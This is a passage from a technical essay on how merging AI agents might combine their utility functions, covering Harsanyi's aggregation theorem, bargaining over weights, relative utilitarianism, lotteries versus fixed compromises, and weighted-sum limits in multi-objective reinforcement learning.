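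Stiennon credited the theorem to an earlier post by Stuart Armstrong, *If you don't know the name of the game*. Armstrong considered two players who must decide how to bargain before they know what game they will face. He proposed that they fix an exchange rate between their utilities in advance and keep to it once they learn the game.

*Complete Class* (Demski, 2018) reaches the same conclusion from statistics. Suppose you don't know which of two possible worlds is real. One action is worth 2 in either world, a second is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and a third is worth 10 in the first world and 1 in the second. Tossing a coin to choose between the second and third actions gives you an expected 5.5 whichever world is real, so you should never take the first, and you can work this out without assigning probabilities to the worlds. The complete class theorem generalizes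 this. If no alternative to a decision rule does better in one world without doing worse in another, the rule maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the worlds.

The proof uses a supporting line and never relies on the worlds being worlds. We can replace them with people, and the probabilities become the people's weights. Demski called this "an amusing mathematical pun" and added that two ideas with the same kind of justification need not be the same thing. Still, Demski considered it an extremely strong argument that a group able to make rational decisions should decide by adding up utilities. (The post covers only finite problems, where efficient choices always have positive weights.)

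A commenter objected to Stiennon's version with the example of someone who values food and water and survives for about as many days as the smaller of the two amounts allows. Offered 1,000 units of one or 100 units of each, a maximizer of a weighted sum takes the 1,000 and dies after a day. Stiennon replied that the theorem doesn't apply to this person, who doesn't want to maximize expected food even when the amount of water is fixed. With three units of water, they would presumably prefer three units of food for certain to an even chance of seven or none. Food and water are both means to survival, so the sum should include survival instead. The objection has less force in a merger, because a predecessor that is an expected-utility agent does want to maximize its own expected utility, whatever the other predecessor gets.

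### Do the weights do any work?

Dai made a more damaging objection in the comments on *A fungibility theorem*. The theorem doesn't provide the weights. To find them, the parties might work out the whole frontier, bargain to a point on it, and calculate the weights from the slope there. They could then build an AI to maximize that weighted sum, but it would only recompute the point they had already chosen by bargaining. Dai asked why they wouldn't just give the AI both utility functions and the bargaining rule.

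The difference matters when the successor faces more than one menu of options. Dai had in mind procedures like Nash's bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If both AIs would get 0 without a deal, the product *u*₁*u*₂ on the quarter circle is highest when the resources are divided equally, and the implied weights are 1 to 1.

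Now suppose the first AI discovers how to make its resources go four times as far. Its utility from a share *s* doubles to √(4*s*), or 2√*s*. The product of the two utilities therefore doubles everywhere on the frontier, and its maximum is still at an equal division. The discovery doesn't change the division Nash's rule selects because the rule doesn't depend on the units in which the parties' utilities are expressed, a property that INET's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* lists among the standard axioms of bargaining theory. But the discovery stretches the circular frontier and changes its slope, so the implied weights at the equal division, now (1.41, 0.71), are 1 to 2. A successor that kept the weights at 1 to 1 would give 80 percent of the resources to the first AI.

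Nash's rule makes an efficient choice from each of the two menus, and each choice maximizes some weighted sum, but no single set of weights fits both choices. As another commenter pointed out, the theorem shows that some weights fit each situation, but those weights can differ between situations, while an agent with a utility function needs one set that fits them all.

### Bargaining before the menu is known

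Stiennon's answer was to judge efficiency before the parties know which menu their successor will face. If they have a prior over the possible menus, they can compare whole plans, each of which specifies a choice from every menu. Every plan gives each party an expected utility, and the parties can mix plans by lottery, so the set of plans is convex and the theorem applies. An efficient plan therefore maximizes one weighted sum of these expected utilities, which requires maximizing the same sum on every menu with positive probability.

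We can check this with the two menus above. Suppose the AIs think the discovery has a 50% chance of happening. Each pair in the table gives the first AI's utility and then the second's.

| Plan | No discovery | Discovery | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining on each menu | 0.707, 0.707 | 1.414, 0.707 | 1.061, 0.707 |
| Fixed weights of 2 to 3 | 0.555, 0.832 | 1.600, 0.600 | 1.077, 0.716 |

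Both AIs do better in expectation with the fixed weights. The first AI accepts a smaller share (31 percent) if there is no discovery in exchange for a larger one (64 percent) if its resources turn out to be worth more to it. Applying Nash bargaining to each menu separately leaves out this trade, although each choice is efficient once the menu is known.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, had already proved a formal version. He considered rules that choose a point from every convex set in a large class, and showed that any efficient rule that also satisfies a linearity condition must be utilitarian, meaning that it adds up utilities. He interpreted the condition in terms of whether people assess social welfare before or after uncertainty is resolved. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* describes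 the utilitarian rule as the only bargaining solution with this kind of "time independence" when the parties face a lottery over unknown future bargaining problems.

The gain in the table depends on commitment. After the discovery, the second AI gets 0.600 under the plan but would get 0.707 from new negotiations under Nash's rule. It would therefore like to reopen the deal, and it might succeed if the two AIs were still separate. A merger prevents this because the second AI has already handed its resources to a successor that keeps to the agreed weights. This is an advantage of merging over a series of trades, and Dai's original comparison of their costs doesn't include it.

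Dai accepted that an efficient plan fits one set of weights, but he pointed out that the parties could also apply their bargaining rule to the plans. In the example, they would choose the plan with the highest product of expected utilities. That plan is efficient in Stiennon's sense, and the weights that fit it are almost exactly 2 to 3. If the AIs thought the discovery 90 percent likely, the same rule would give weights of about 1 to 1.9. The weights still depend on what the parties believe when they bargain, so no single weighted sum reproduces the rule for all priors.

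Dai answered the objection that in real life there is only one prior by saying that an efficient procedure need not be the same algorithm as expected-utility maximization. Efficiency alone therefore can't be a reason to adopt that algorithm. Stiennon later agreed that this distinction explained part of their disagreement. An agent whose policy happens to maximize some function can follow that policy without computing expected values.

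The predecessors can bargain once and build the resulting weights into the successor. Or they can build in both utility functions, the bargaining rule and the prior they held at the time, and have the successor work out the plan itself. If it makes no mistakes, its actions will fit the same weights either way. They should avoid building a successor that bargains afresh for them each time it faces a new menu of options, because in the example both of them expect to do worse that way.

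## What do the weights tell us, and what do they leave open?

Each weight multiplies a predecessor's utility function, and the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. The same successor can therefore have weights of 1 and 2 or weights of 1 and 20, depending on the units we choose for its predecessors' utilities. So weights of 1 and 2 don't mean that the second predecessor has two thirds of the control over the successor.

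### One successor, many weights

A, B and C have their earlier utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With weights of 1 and 2, the successor's totals are 1 for A, 2 for B and 1.2 for C, so it chooses B. If we multiply all the first party's utilities by ten, its preferences stay the same, but the totals become 10, 2 and 4.8, and the successor switches to A. To restore the original successor, we have to divide the first party's weight by ten, which makes the weights 0.1 and 2.

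Two AIs that agree on "equal weights" therefore haven't settled how to combine their utility functions until they also agree on units. Suppose they build a successor that adds up the utility functions they submit. Either AI could gain almost complete control over the successor's choices by multiplying its own function by a million, without misreporting its preferences.

If the weights are 1 and 2, the successor will take one unit from the second party only if the first gains at least two. We can also state this exchange rate without units by describing a choice. The successor with totals of 1, 2 and 1.2 for A, B and C is indifferent between C for certain and a lottery that gives B with a 20 percent chance and A otherwise. This indifference holds however the parties write their utilities, so it is safer to put in an agreement than a pair of weights.

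An exchange rate compares one party's gains with the other's, although nothing in the parties' preferences makes those gains comparable. The philosopher John Broome traced the comparison to the assumption that the successor has complete preferences. If it can rank any two options, it can rank a pair where one party gains and the other loses. Mongin thought that other premises contribute too, but agreed that the theorem assumes some comparison and derives only its form. In a merger, the parties create the comparison when they agree on a bargain.

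Even with the units fixed, different weights can describe the same successor, as they do when A and B are the only outcomes. In that case *u*₂ = 1 − *u*₁ and the weighted sum is

*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂(1 − *u*₁) = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)*u*₁ + *w*₂,

so the successor's preferences depend only on which weight is larger.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, state that the weights are unique exactly when no party's utility function equals a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. In their three-party example, the third party's utility is 2*u*₁ + 2*u*₂. Suppose the successor has this same utility function. We could give it weights of 2, 2 and 0, as if it ignored the third party, or weights of 0, 0 and 1, as if it served only the third party. Weights of 4, 4 and −1 also work, but they make the successor look hostile to the third party, even though the two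 have identical preferences.

### The dispute over utilitarianism

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that the best state of affairs is the one with the most total well-being. In passages that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, Sen objected that the theorem yields "only linearity". The theorem's utilities are numbers that represent choices among lotteries, and Harsanyi had not shown that they measure how well off anyone is.

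Suppose we could measure well-being directly, and that each of two people has a utility equal to the square root of their well-being. In the first of two outcomes, one person has 100 units of well-being and the other has none. In the second, both have 36. Total well-being is 100 in the first and 72 in the second, so a utilitarian prefers the first. But an observer who adds the two utilities gets 10 for the first and 12 for the second, and so prefers the second. This observer satisfies all of Harsanyi's conditions without being a utilitarian.

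Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, developed the objection. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms are conditions on preferences, and any formula that ranks the lotteries in the same order describes those preferences equally well. For instance, if the parties' expected utilities are never negative, we could square them and call the results *V*₁ and *V*₂. A successor with equal weights then maximizes √*V*₁ + √*V*₂. It makes the same choices as before, but its formula is no longer a weighted sum of *V*₁ and *V*₂. In Weymark's view, the sum in Harsanyi's theorem comes from an arbitrary choice of numbers and has no ethical significance.

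Fleurbaey and Mongin answered by considering a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being and has no view yet about lotteries. They assumed that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries while obeying the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking maximizes a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. This sum must give the same ranking of riskless outcomes as total well-being.

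The square roots fail this test. A utilitarian finds all divisions of 100 units of well-being equally good. A weighted sum of square roots ranks (100, 0) and (0, 100) equally only if the weights are equal. But with both weights set to 1, the sum is 10 for those two divisions and about 14.1 for (50, 50). Fleurbaey and Mongin proved that, if the outcomes are varied enough and the functions continuous, the two rankings can agree only if each person's utility rises in a straight line with their well-being. In that case, anyone who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions maximizes a weighted sum of well-being. The weights may still be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin call "a weakness from the perspective of utilitarianism".

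Their argument depends on the utilitarian accepting Pareto indifference for lotteries. In the example, both people are indifferent between 25 units for certain and an even chance of 100 or none. If one coin toss decides for both of them, the average total is 100, against 50 for the certain option, so a utilitarian who goes by the average total prefers the toss. A critic could say that the utilitarian is right to prefer it and should ignore the individuals' caution. Fleurbaey and Mongin take doubts about the Pareto condition seriously, but regard them as separate from Sen's objection that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism.

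Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that the dispute is mostly about words, because before decision theory "well-being" probably had no settled scale on which one gain could be exactly twice another. Harsanyi was therefore free to supply one from choices among lotteries. Broome argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory already contains such a scale, because it includes an operation for mixing lotteries as well as a preference relation. Weymark (2004), *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, extends the original criticism to this fuller description of the theory. The next year, Weymark (2005) conceded that Broome and Mathias Risse had identified a feature that he and Sen had ignored, but still found no compelling ethical reason to use the scale.

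### What is left of the objection in a merger

Most of this dispute doesn't matter to merging AIs. They want a successor that will choose well for them under uncertainty, and the theorem's utilities describe what each of them would choose under uncertainty. The sum doesn't have to measure welfare, and the AIs don't have to have any. Weymark's point about notation is still correct, but it only means that engineers could write the successor's goal in another form.

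Sen's second complaint does carry over. He wanted a rule whose weights don't depend on the utility functions it combines. Harsanyi's theorem shows that, for one fixed set of predecessors, some weights fit their successor. If one predecessor had slightly different goals, the theorem would allow completely different weights. It therefore gives the parties no method for turning their goals into a successor.

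Choosing convenient units doesn't provide a method either. Suppose a successor has weights of 99 and 1. We can multiply the first party's utilities by 99, give both parties a weight of 1, and say that they count equally, although the successor hasn't changed. Mongin rejected this way of deriving equal weights from weighted sums. To justify equal weights, we need a further axiom about how the successor would differ if its predecessors' preferences were different.

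Mongin proved that the successor must always side with the same party when the parties' preferences conflict if it satisfies strong Pareto, its choices don't depend on anyone's units, and it compares two options only by the parties' utilities for those two options. If it sided with each party in some conflicts, a change of units could turn one kind of conflict into the other and so change its choice. To avoid always favoring the same party, the successor has to use other outcomes too to fix each party's scale.

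### Relative utilitarianism

Relative utilitarianism scales each party's utilities so that its worst outcome gets 0 and its best gets 1, then adds them with equal weights. Multiplying a party's original utility function by ten has no effect, because the scaling cancels it. Moving one party from its worst outcome to its best counts the same as doing so for the other.

Peitler and Schlag derived two versions of this rule by relaxing the conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a famous result about combining preferences. In their framework there is a set of possible outcomes, of which only some, the menu, are available at a given time. They began with five axioms:

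- Rationality: the successor's preferences among lotteries over the menu obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- Strong Pareto, as in Harsanyi's theorem.
- Anonymity: if the parties swapped preferences with each other, the successor would rank everything as before.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ranking of the menu doesn't depend on the parties' preferences about outcomes outside it.
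- Menu independence: removing an outcome from the menu doesn't change how the successor ranks the rest.

No rule satisfies all five. The last two together prevent the successor from using other outcomes to fix the scales, so Peitler and Schlag weakened one of them at a time. They call an outcome comparable to a set of others if each party is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set. The lottery can differ between parties. This means that no party considers the outcome better than everything in the set or worse than everything in it.

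Their first theorem keeps independence of irrelevant alternatives but applies menu independence only when the removed outcomes are comparable to those that remain. The only rule that satisfies these axioms scales each party's utilities from 0 to 1 on the current menu and adds them. The second theorem keeps full menu independence but weakens independence of irrelevant alternatives. Preferences about unavailable outcomes can then affect the result, unless those outcomes are comparable to the available ones both before and after the preferences change. The only rule that satisfies this second set of axioms also adds scaled utilities, but scales them over all possible outcomes. Both theorems require at least 2*n* + 4 possible outcomes for *n* parties, which is eight for two predecessors.

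The equal weights follow from comparing A and B, each of which is the best outcome for one party and the worst for the other. Suppose only these two are available and the successor prefers A. If the parties swap preferences, anonymity requires the successor to still prefer A. But the swapped situation is the original one with the names of A and B exchanged, so a successor that ignores names would have to prefer B. Peitler and Schlag show that their axioms make the successor ignore names in cases like this one. The successor must therefore be indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a weighted sum gives that result only if the weights are equal. The successor remains indifferent when C is added, because C is comparable to A and B.

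These axioms go well beyond Harsanyi's, which are only rationality and a Pareto condition. Of these, merging AIs would be most likely to dispute anonymity. An AI with ten times the resources of the other has little reason to accept a successor that would be the same if their positions were reversed, and it can refuse without violating Harsanyi's axioms. Without anonymity, any fixed positive weights on the scaled utilities satisfy the remaining axioms, so the parties would have a common scale but still have to bargain over the weights.

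### Which outcomes set the scale?

Peitler and Schlag use an example from Pearce about five children to argue that unavailable outcomes can matter. Under option *x*, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under *y*, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we scale each child's utility from 0 to 1 using only these two options, *x* scores 4 and *y* scores 1, because losing one toy counts as much as dying. Suppose the scale also covers outcomes in which each of the other children dies. If *y* is then worth 0.999 to every child, it scores 4.995, while *x* still scores 4.

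The choice of scale also matters for the two AIs that divide one unit of resources and may discover how to make the first AI's share go four times as far. Each AI's utility runs from 0 to 1, but the discovery raises the first AI's maximum to 2. Scaling to each menu separately cancels this difference, so the successor divides the resources equally with or without the discovery. If we scale to all possible outcomes, we divide the first AI's utility by 2 in both cases, so without the discovery the successor gives it 20 percent of the resources.

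The AIs could also apply the menu rule once, before they know about the discovery, and treat whole plans as the menu. If the discovery has a 50 percent chance, the first AI's expected utility ranges from 0 to 1.5 and the second's from 0 to 1. Scaling both ranges to the same length gives weights in the ratio 2 to 3.

| Scale set by | First AI's share, no discovery | First AI's share, discovery | Expected utilities |
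|---|---|---|---|
| Each menu separately | 50% | 50% | 1.061, 0.707 |
| All possible outcomes | 20% | 50% | 0.931, 0.801 |
| Whole plans | 31% | 64% | 1.077, 0.716 |

The first rule reproduces Nash bargaining on each menu, and the third reproduces fixed weights of 2 to 3. These are the two plans compared earlier, so both AIs prefer the third rule to the first. The second rule is also efficient, because its exchange rate is fixed, but the first AI does worse under it than under either of the others.

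Peitler and Schlag recommend menu scaling for bargaining, counting only outcomes that every party finds at least as good as no deal. For public policy, they recommend scaling to all possible outcomes. A merger begins as a bargain, but the successor then has to make many decisions, as a policymaker does. Applying the menu rule once, to whole plans, suits both stages.

Scaling to all possible outcomes also gives the AIs a reason to dispute which outcomes belong on the list. Suppose the first AI's utilities run from 0 to 1, and someone adds a conceivable disaster that it would rate at −9. Its scale must now cover ten units instead of one, so everything it cared about before counts for a tenth as much, even if the disaster could never happen.

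## When is a lottery better than a fixed compromise?

Two predecessors can agree on units and on their relative bargaining power and still find no weights that both will accept. This happens when options A, B and C give them utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the weighted sums are *w* for A, 1 − *w* for B and 0.4 for C. The larger of *w* and 1 − *w* is always at least 0.5, so no weights make the successor choose C.

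Both parties should prefer a fair toss between A and B to C, because the toss gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5. They also prefer any lottery in which A's chance is between 40 and 60 percent to C. But a weighted-sum successor has no reason to toss a coin. It picks A if *w* is 0.51 and B if *w* is 0.49. If *w* is exactly 0.5, it is indifferent between A, B and every lottery over the two, so the outcome depends on how it breaks ties.

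Suppose the parties find a better compromise and C rises to (0.6, 0.6). Its weighted sum is 0.6 whatever the weights are, so the successor chooses C whenever *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6. Both parties prefer this C to the fair toss, and they can get it without setting the weights very precisely. If C were (0.5, 0.5), both would be indifferent between it and the toss.

### What lotteries do to the frontier

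If you put a pin at each feasible point on the graph and stretch a rubber band around all the pins, the area inside the band is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the points. Lotteries over the outcomes can reach every point in the hull and none outside it.

If the original frontier has a dent, lotteries between the points on either side form a straight line across it. With C at (0.4, 0.4), that line runs from A to B. For every point in the dent, some lottery on the line is better for both parties, so expected-utility agents who can use lotteries never need to settle for such a point.

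The lotteries between two options lie on a straight line, however, so they all tie under the one ratio of weights that supports that line. Under any other ratio, the successor chooses one end of the line or an option off it. So a lottery can fill a gap in the feasible set, but the weights don't determine which lottery the successor should use.

The parties also have to mix the right outcomes. With C at (0.6, 0.6), the frontier runs from A to C and from C to B. Suppose the parties agree that the first should get 0.8. A lottery with an 80 percent chance of A and a 20 percent chance of B gives the second party 0.2. An even chance of A or C also gives the first party 0.8, but it gives the second 0.3. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the general rule, which is to mix only "adjacent" options, meaning that the line between them lies on the outer edge of the hull.

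### Paperclips and staples

Dai noticed the problem in September 2008, after he had proposed that AIs merge by adding their utility functions. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise.

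At most one of the two AIs can succeed. Both would fail if they fought a war that devastated them, or if each converted half the universe. The obvious compromise, an equal division, is therefore worth nothing to either.

If the paperclip AI and the staple AI build a successor that adds their utilities, it gains 1 utility from reaching either target and can reach only one. It will pursue whichever target it is more likely to reach, even if the difference is tiny. If both AIs know beforehand that paperclips are slightly easier, the staple AI would get nothing from the merger, so it refuses. In Dai's view, the staple AI should agree only if the merger gives it a chance of success close to 50 percent.

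How much an AI should insist on depends on what it would get without a deal. Suppose a war would give each AI a 30 percent chance of reaching its target, with a 40 percent chance that both fail. Suppose the successor is sure to reach whichever target it pursues. Then both AIs can accept any lottery that gives each at least a 30 percent chance, so the chance of paperclips can be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. The merger removes the 40 percent chance of joint failure, and the AIs bargain over how to divide that 40 percent between their targets.

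Success may be less certain. If the successor's chance of success is 0.9 with paperclips and 0.8 with staples, only weights of 8 and 9 produce a tie:

8 × 0.9 = 9 × 0.8 = 7.2.

With any other ratio, the successor pursues one target for certain. If the totals are tied and its estimate for paperclips falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the total for paperclips drops to 7.12 and the successor makes only staples. A capable successor would keep refining its estimates, so the tie probably wouldn't last long. Even while it lasted, the tie wouldn't guarantee either AI any particular chance of getting its target.

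An explicit lottery is much less sensitive to these estimates. If the successor pursues paperclips with probability *p*, the two AIs have chances of 0.9*p* and 0.8(1 − *p*). Both chances are at least 0.3, the chance each would have in a war, as long as *p* is between 33.3 and 62.5 percent. Nash's rule maximizes the product of the two AIs' gains over war, which puts *p* in the middle of this range, at about 48 percent. The paperclip AI then has a chance of 0.431 and the staple AI 0.417. If the estimate for paperclips falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the same lottery still gives the paperclip AI 0.426.

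The argument against fixed weights assumes that the AIs know the success rates before they merge. If they don't, fixed weights can be better than a coin toss. Suppose the success rates are equally likely to be 0.9 for paperclips and 0.8 for staples, or the reverse, and the successor will find out which before it acts. With equal weights, it pursues the easier target. Each AI then has a 0.5 chance that its target is chosen and a 0.9 chance of success if it is, for an overall chance of 0.45. If the AIs instead chose the target by a coin toss in advance, and the successor pursued it regardless of what it learned, each AI's chance would be half the average success rate, or 0.425.

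In this case the successor's discovery of which target is easier replaces the coin, and also directs effort to the target more likely to succeed. But this requires the AIs to be fairly unsure beforehand which target is easier. If they are almost certain that paperclips will be easier, equal weights leave the staple AI with almost no chance. Raising its weight helps only if the successor would then choose staples in enough of the possible cases. Otherwise the AIs need a coin again.

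### Drawing the weights at random

Vladimir Slepnev, who took part in later forum discussions about merging AIs, proposed a remedy that keeps the weighted sum. The parties bargain over a probability distribution on weights instead of the weights themselves. They then draw once from this distribution and build the successor with the weights drawn.

The paperclip and staple AIs could agree on a 48 percent chance of weights of 10 to 1 and a 52 percent chance of weights of 1 to 10. After the draw, the successor simply maximizes a weighted sum. If the weights are 10 to 1, paperclips score 9 and staples 0.8, so a small revision of the estimates won't change its choice. The AIs could also use weights of 1 and 0, but a small positive weight for the loser is generally safer, because the successor will then still help the loser when this doesn't set back the winner's goal.

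In this example the lottery must be a single draw. A successor that tossed a fair coin for every galaxy would turn about half the universe into paperclips and half into staples. Neither AI would get the 60 percent it needs, so both would end up with the worthless compromise.

Both AIs have to give up control of their resources before they draw the weights, because otherwise the loser would rather go to war, with its 30 percent chance of winning, than accept almost nothing. They also need a source of randomness that neither can rig. In one standard method, each AI commits to a secret number, and the two numbers together decide the result once both are revealed. An AI that saw the other's number first could still refuse to reveal its own, so the agreement needs a rule for that case, such as treating a refusal as a loss.

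Slepnev also considered points that this method can miss. One is the point where a straight stretch of the frontier bends smoothly into a curve. Only one ratio of weights makes that point optimal, and it makes every other point on the straight stretch equally good. A lottery over other feasible points can't reach that point either, because it isn't a mixture of them.

Slepnev's answer was to give the successor a list of goals in order of priority, known as a lexicographic ordering. For instance, it could maximize *u*₁ + *u*₂ and use *u*₁ only to break ties. This successor chooses the end of the straight stretch that is best for the first party. If the tie-breaker is *u*₂ instead, it chooses the other end. A random draw between the two successors can reach every point in between.

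A tie-breaker also solves the earlier problem with zero weights. If a successor with weights of 1 and 0 uses the second AI's utility to break ties, it gives the second AI whatever the first can't use.

With a finite number of outcomes, two parties can reach any point on a straight stretch without tie-breakers by holding a lottery between the corners at its ends, since some positive weights select each corner. Slepnev accepted that tie-breakers probably don't matter in such cases. They also matter little on smooth frontiers, since a slight change in the weights usually brings the successor very close to the point that requires a tie-breaker. A successor with a strict tie-breaker violates the continuity axiom, because no gain in *u*₁, however large, makes up for even the smallest loss in *u*₁ + *u*₂.

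### How many candidates a draw needs

Two parties never need a lottery over more than two candidate successors. This is because every efficient point can either be reached with a single successor or lies on a line segment between two points that can each be reached that way.

With three parties the graph has three dimensions, and the flat parts of the frontier can be polygons. A line from one corner of a polygon through any point inside it continues until it meets a side. The inside point is a mixture of that corner and the point where the line meets the side, which is itself a mixture of the side's two ends, so three corners are enough. Each further party can add one dimension to the flat parts, and the same construction then needs one more corner. So *n* parties need at most *n* candidates.

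Carathéodory's theorem is the general result about mixing corners. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, use it to find the best policy for a machine with *K* objectives. If the designer always prefers an improvement in one objective when nothing else gets worse, the best policy is a mixture of at most *K* deterministic policies, each of which involves no randomness. An arbitrary point in *K* dimensions might need a mixture of *K* + 1, but efficient points lie on the boundary, whose flat parts have at most *K* − 1 dimensions.

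We can't lower the bound. Suppose a third AI wants 60 percent of the universe as thumbtacks. A single successor can satisfy only one of the three AIs, so a lottery that gives all of them a chance needs three candidate successors.

All the candidates in an efficient lottery maximize the same weighted sum. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, the weights are 8 to 9 whether paperclips have a 35 percent chance or a 60 percent chance. On a flat stretch, then, you can tell who got the better deal from the probabilities but not from the weights.

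### Curved, dented and flat frontiers

The two AIs dividing one unit of resources needed no lottery because each valued a share *s* at √*s*. If we change how they value their shares, we can get all three kinds of frontier.

| Value of a share *s* | Frontier | Equal division | Fair toss for everything | First AI's share with weights of 51 to 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*s* | Curves outward | 0.71 each | 0.5 each | 52% |
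| *s* | Flat | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 100% |
| *s*² | Dented | 0.25 each | 0.5 each | 100% |

A fixed weighted sum works well in the first row, where each extra bit of resources is worth less than the last. The AIs prefer dividing the resources to gambling for them, and a small change in the weights makes a small change in the shares.

In the last row, each extra bit is worth more than the one before. This might be true for an AI with a single huge project that is of little use half finished. Both AIs therefore prefer the toss to an equal division. Dai's 60 percent threshold is an extreme case, in which the entire gain comes when an AI reaches the threshold.

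The AIs in the middle row value every bit of resources equally. The lottery and the equal division are equally good for both of them, so they have three ways to share the benefits:

- They can draw the successor's weights at random.
- They can assign a fixed share of the resources to each goal.
- They can give the successor weights of exactly 1 to 1 and a rule for ties, such as "divide equally".

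A small change can make the rule for ties irrelevant. If the first AI's factories become 1 percent more productive, the tie disappears and the successor gives the first AI everything. Fixed shares would stay the same, but they restrict the options over which the successor can maximize a weighted sum. This arrangement is more like the treaty over outer space than a full merger.

The utilities already include each AI's attitude to risk, so the fact that fixed shares leave neither AI with nothing is not a further reason to prefer them to a lottery. An AI that minded the risk would value half of the resources at more than 0.5, and it would belong in the first row. In practice few frontiers are perfectly flat, and a slight curve would be enough to make one option better. Slightly diminishing returns favour a division, while fixed costs or economies of scale favour a lottery.

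All-or-nothing choices like those in the last column also arise in charitable giving. *A fungibility theorem* lists a good reason not to split donations among charities as one consequence of maximizing a weighted sum of one's values. A small donor hardly changes how much good the next dollar does at any charity, so the donor's frontier is nearly flat, and the weighted sum is highest when everything goes to one charity.

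*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* points out that payments between the parties also flatten the frontier, and that it becomes completely flat when each party has enough of some resource to pay for any change in the outcome. Each payment takes a fixed amount of utility from one party and gives a fixed amount to the other, so increasing the payment traces a straight line. Payments can also make a lottery unnecessary. If the first party gets its favourite outcome, A, and pays the second party something that each of them values at 0.5, both end up with 0.5 for certain.

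### Weighted sums in machine learning

Engineers have the same problem when they design something with several objectives, such as low cost and high strength. They usually add up the objectives with various weights and see which designs score best. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examines the weaknesses of this method, two of which appear in MIT lecture slides by de Weck and Willcox. Evenly spaced weights often produce designs that bunch together in a few parts of the frontier, and no weights find the efficient designs in a dent in the frontier.

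In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a machine learns which actions to take from several kinds of reward at once. A weighted sum combines these into a single reward, so standard learning methods apply. In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008), Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues argued that this approach has fundamental limits and that a system should instead produce a set of policies approximating the whole Pareto frontier.

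*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* has an example much like A, B and C, adapted from a 1982 paper by D. J. White. A machine repeatedly chooses among three actions with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Suppose each reward counts for 90 percent as much as the one before it. Always taking the third action then gives a total of 10 on each objective. If the machine alternates between the first two actions, it gets about 15.8 on the first objective and 14.2 on the second. If it tosses a fair coin once at the start to pick one of those two actions and always takes that action, its expected total is 15 on each.

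Taking turns can therefore also replace a lottery if the parties' utilities add up over time. The paperclip and staple AIs can't take turns with the universe. When utilities do add up, the machine can also make random choices as it goes along. Luo and Pappas showed that the policies at neighbouring corners of the hull differ in only one state (one of the situations the machine can be in). The machine needs to choose at random only in that state to reach a point between two such corners.

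According to the survey, if a machine may use random policies, its designer needs only the policies that are optimal for some choice of weights, because mixtures of those are at least as good as anything in a dent in the frontier. The rest of the frontier matters only if the policy has to be deterministic. The survey's example is medical treatment, where it may be wrong to choose a patient's treatment at random. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) proves a similar result for decisions that trade performance against fairness. Random policies reach the convex hull of what deterministic ones achieve, so they improve on the deterministic frontier only where it has a dent.

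Allowing random policies also means that every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the utilities. The feasible set then has flat sides, and *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that strictly positive weights are enough to find them all.

Recent experiments with deterministic options confirm that dents in the frontier are an obstacle. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), a learner tried 11 sets of weights and still failed to recover the frontier. The same experiments tested the Chebyshev rule, which chooses the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. For A, B and C, the ideal point is (1, 1). With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.6 for C, so the rule chooses C.

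In theory, the Chebyshev rule can find options in a dent in the frontier, but the learner that used it found varied solutions and then lost some of them. A method that tracks all the undominated options found most of the frontier. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that a smoothed version of the rule handles dents better than weighted sums do, but still has trouble when the frontier also has breaks. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several other nonlinear rules that are well motivated in theory, and how they failed in training.

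Random policies remove the dents in the frontier but leave its flat stretches. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, point out that weighted sums then tend to find only the corners, because the weights don't determine which point to choose on a flat stretch. They prove that the smoothed Chebyshev rule selects exactly one efficient point for each setting of the user's preferences, and that this point moves gradually as the preferences change. On eight standard test tasks, their learning method had the best average rank for how much of the frontier it covered.

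Merging AIs could use such a rule to choose their lottery. If the parties have equal weights and policies can be randomized, the rule selects the fair coin toss between A and B, where each party's shortfall is 0.5. The successor that considered only the smaller of the two utilities rejected this toss because it compared them after the coin had landed. Kubo and colleagues apply their rule to the parties' expected returns, which are 0.5 each, so the toss beats C. The toss also beats both A and B, so a successor that follows this rule isn't an expected-utility agent.

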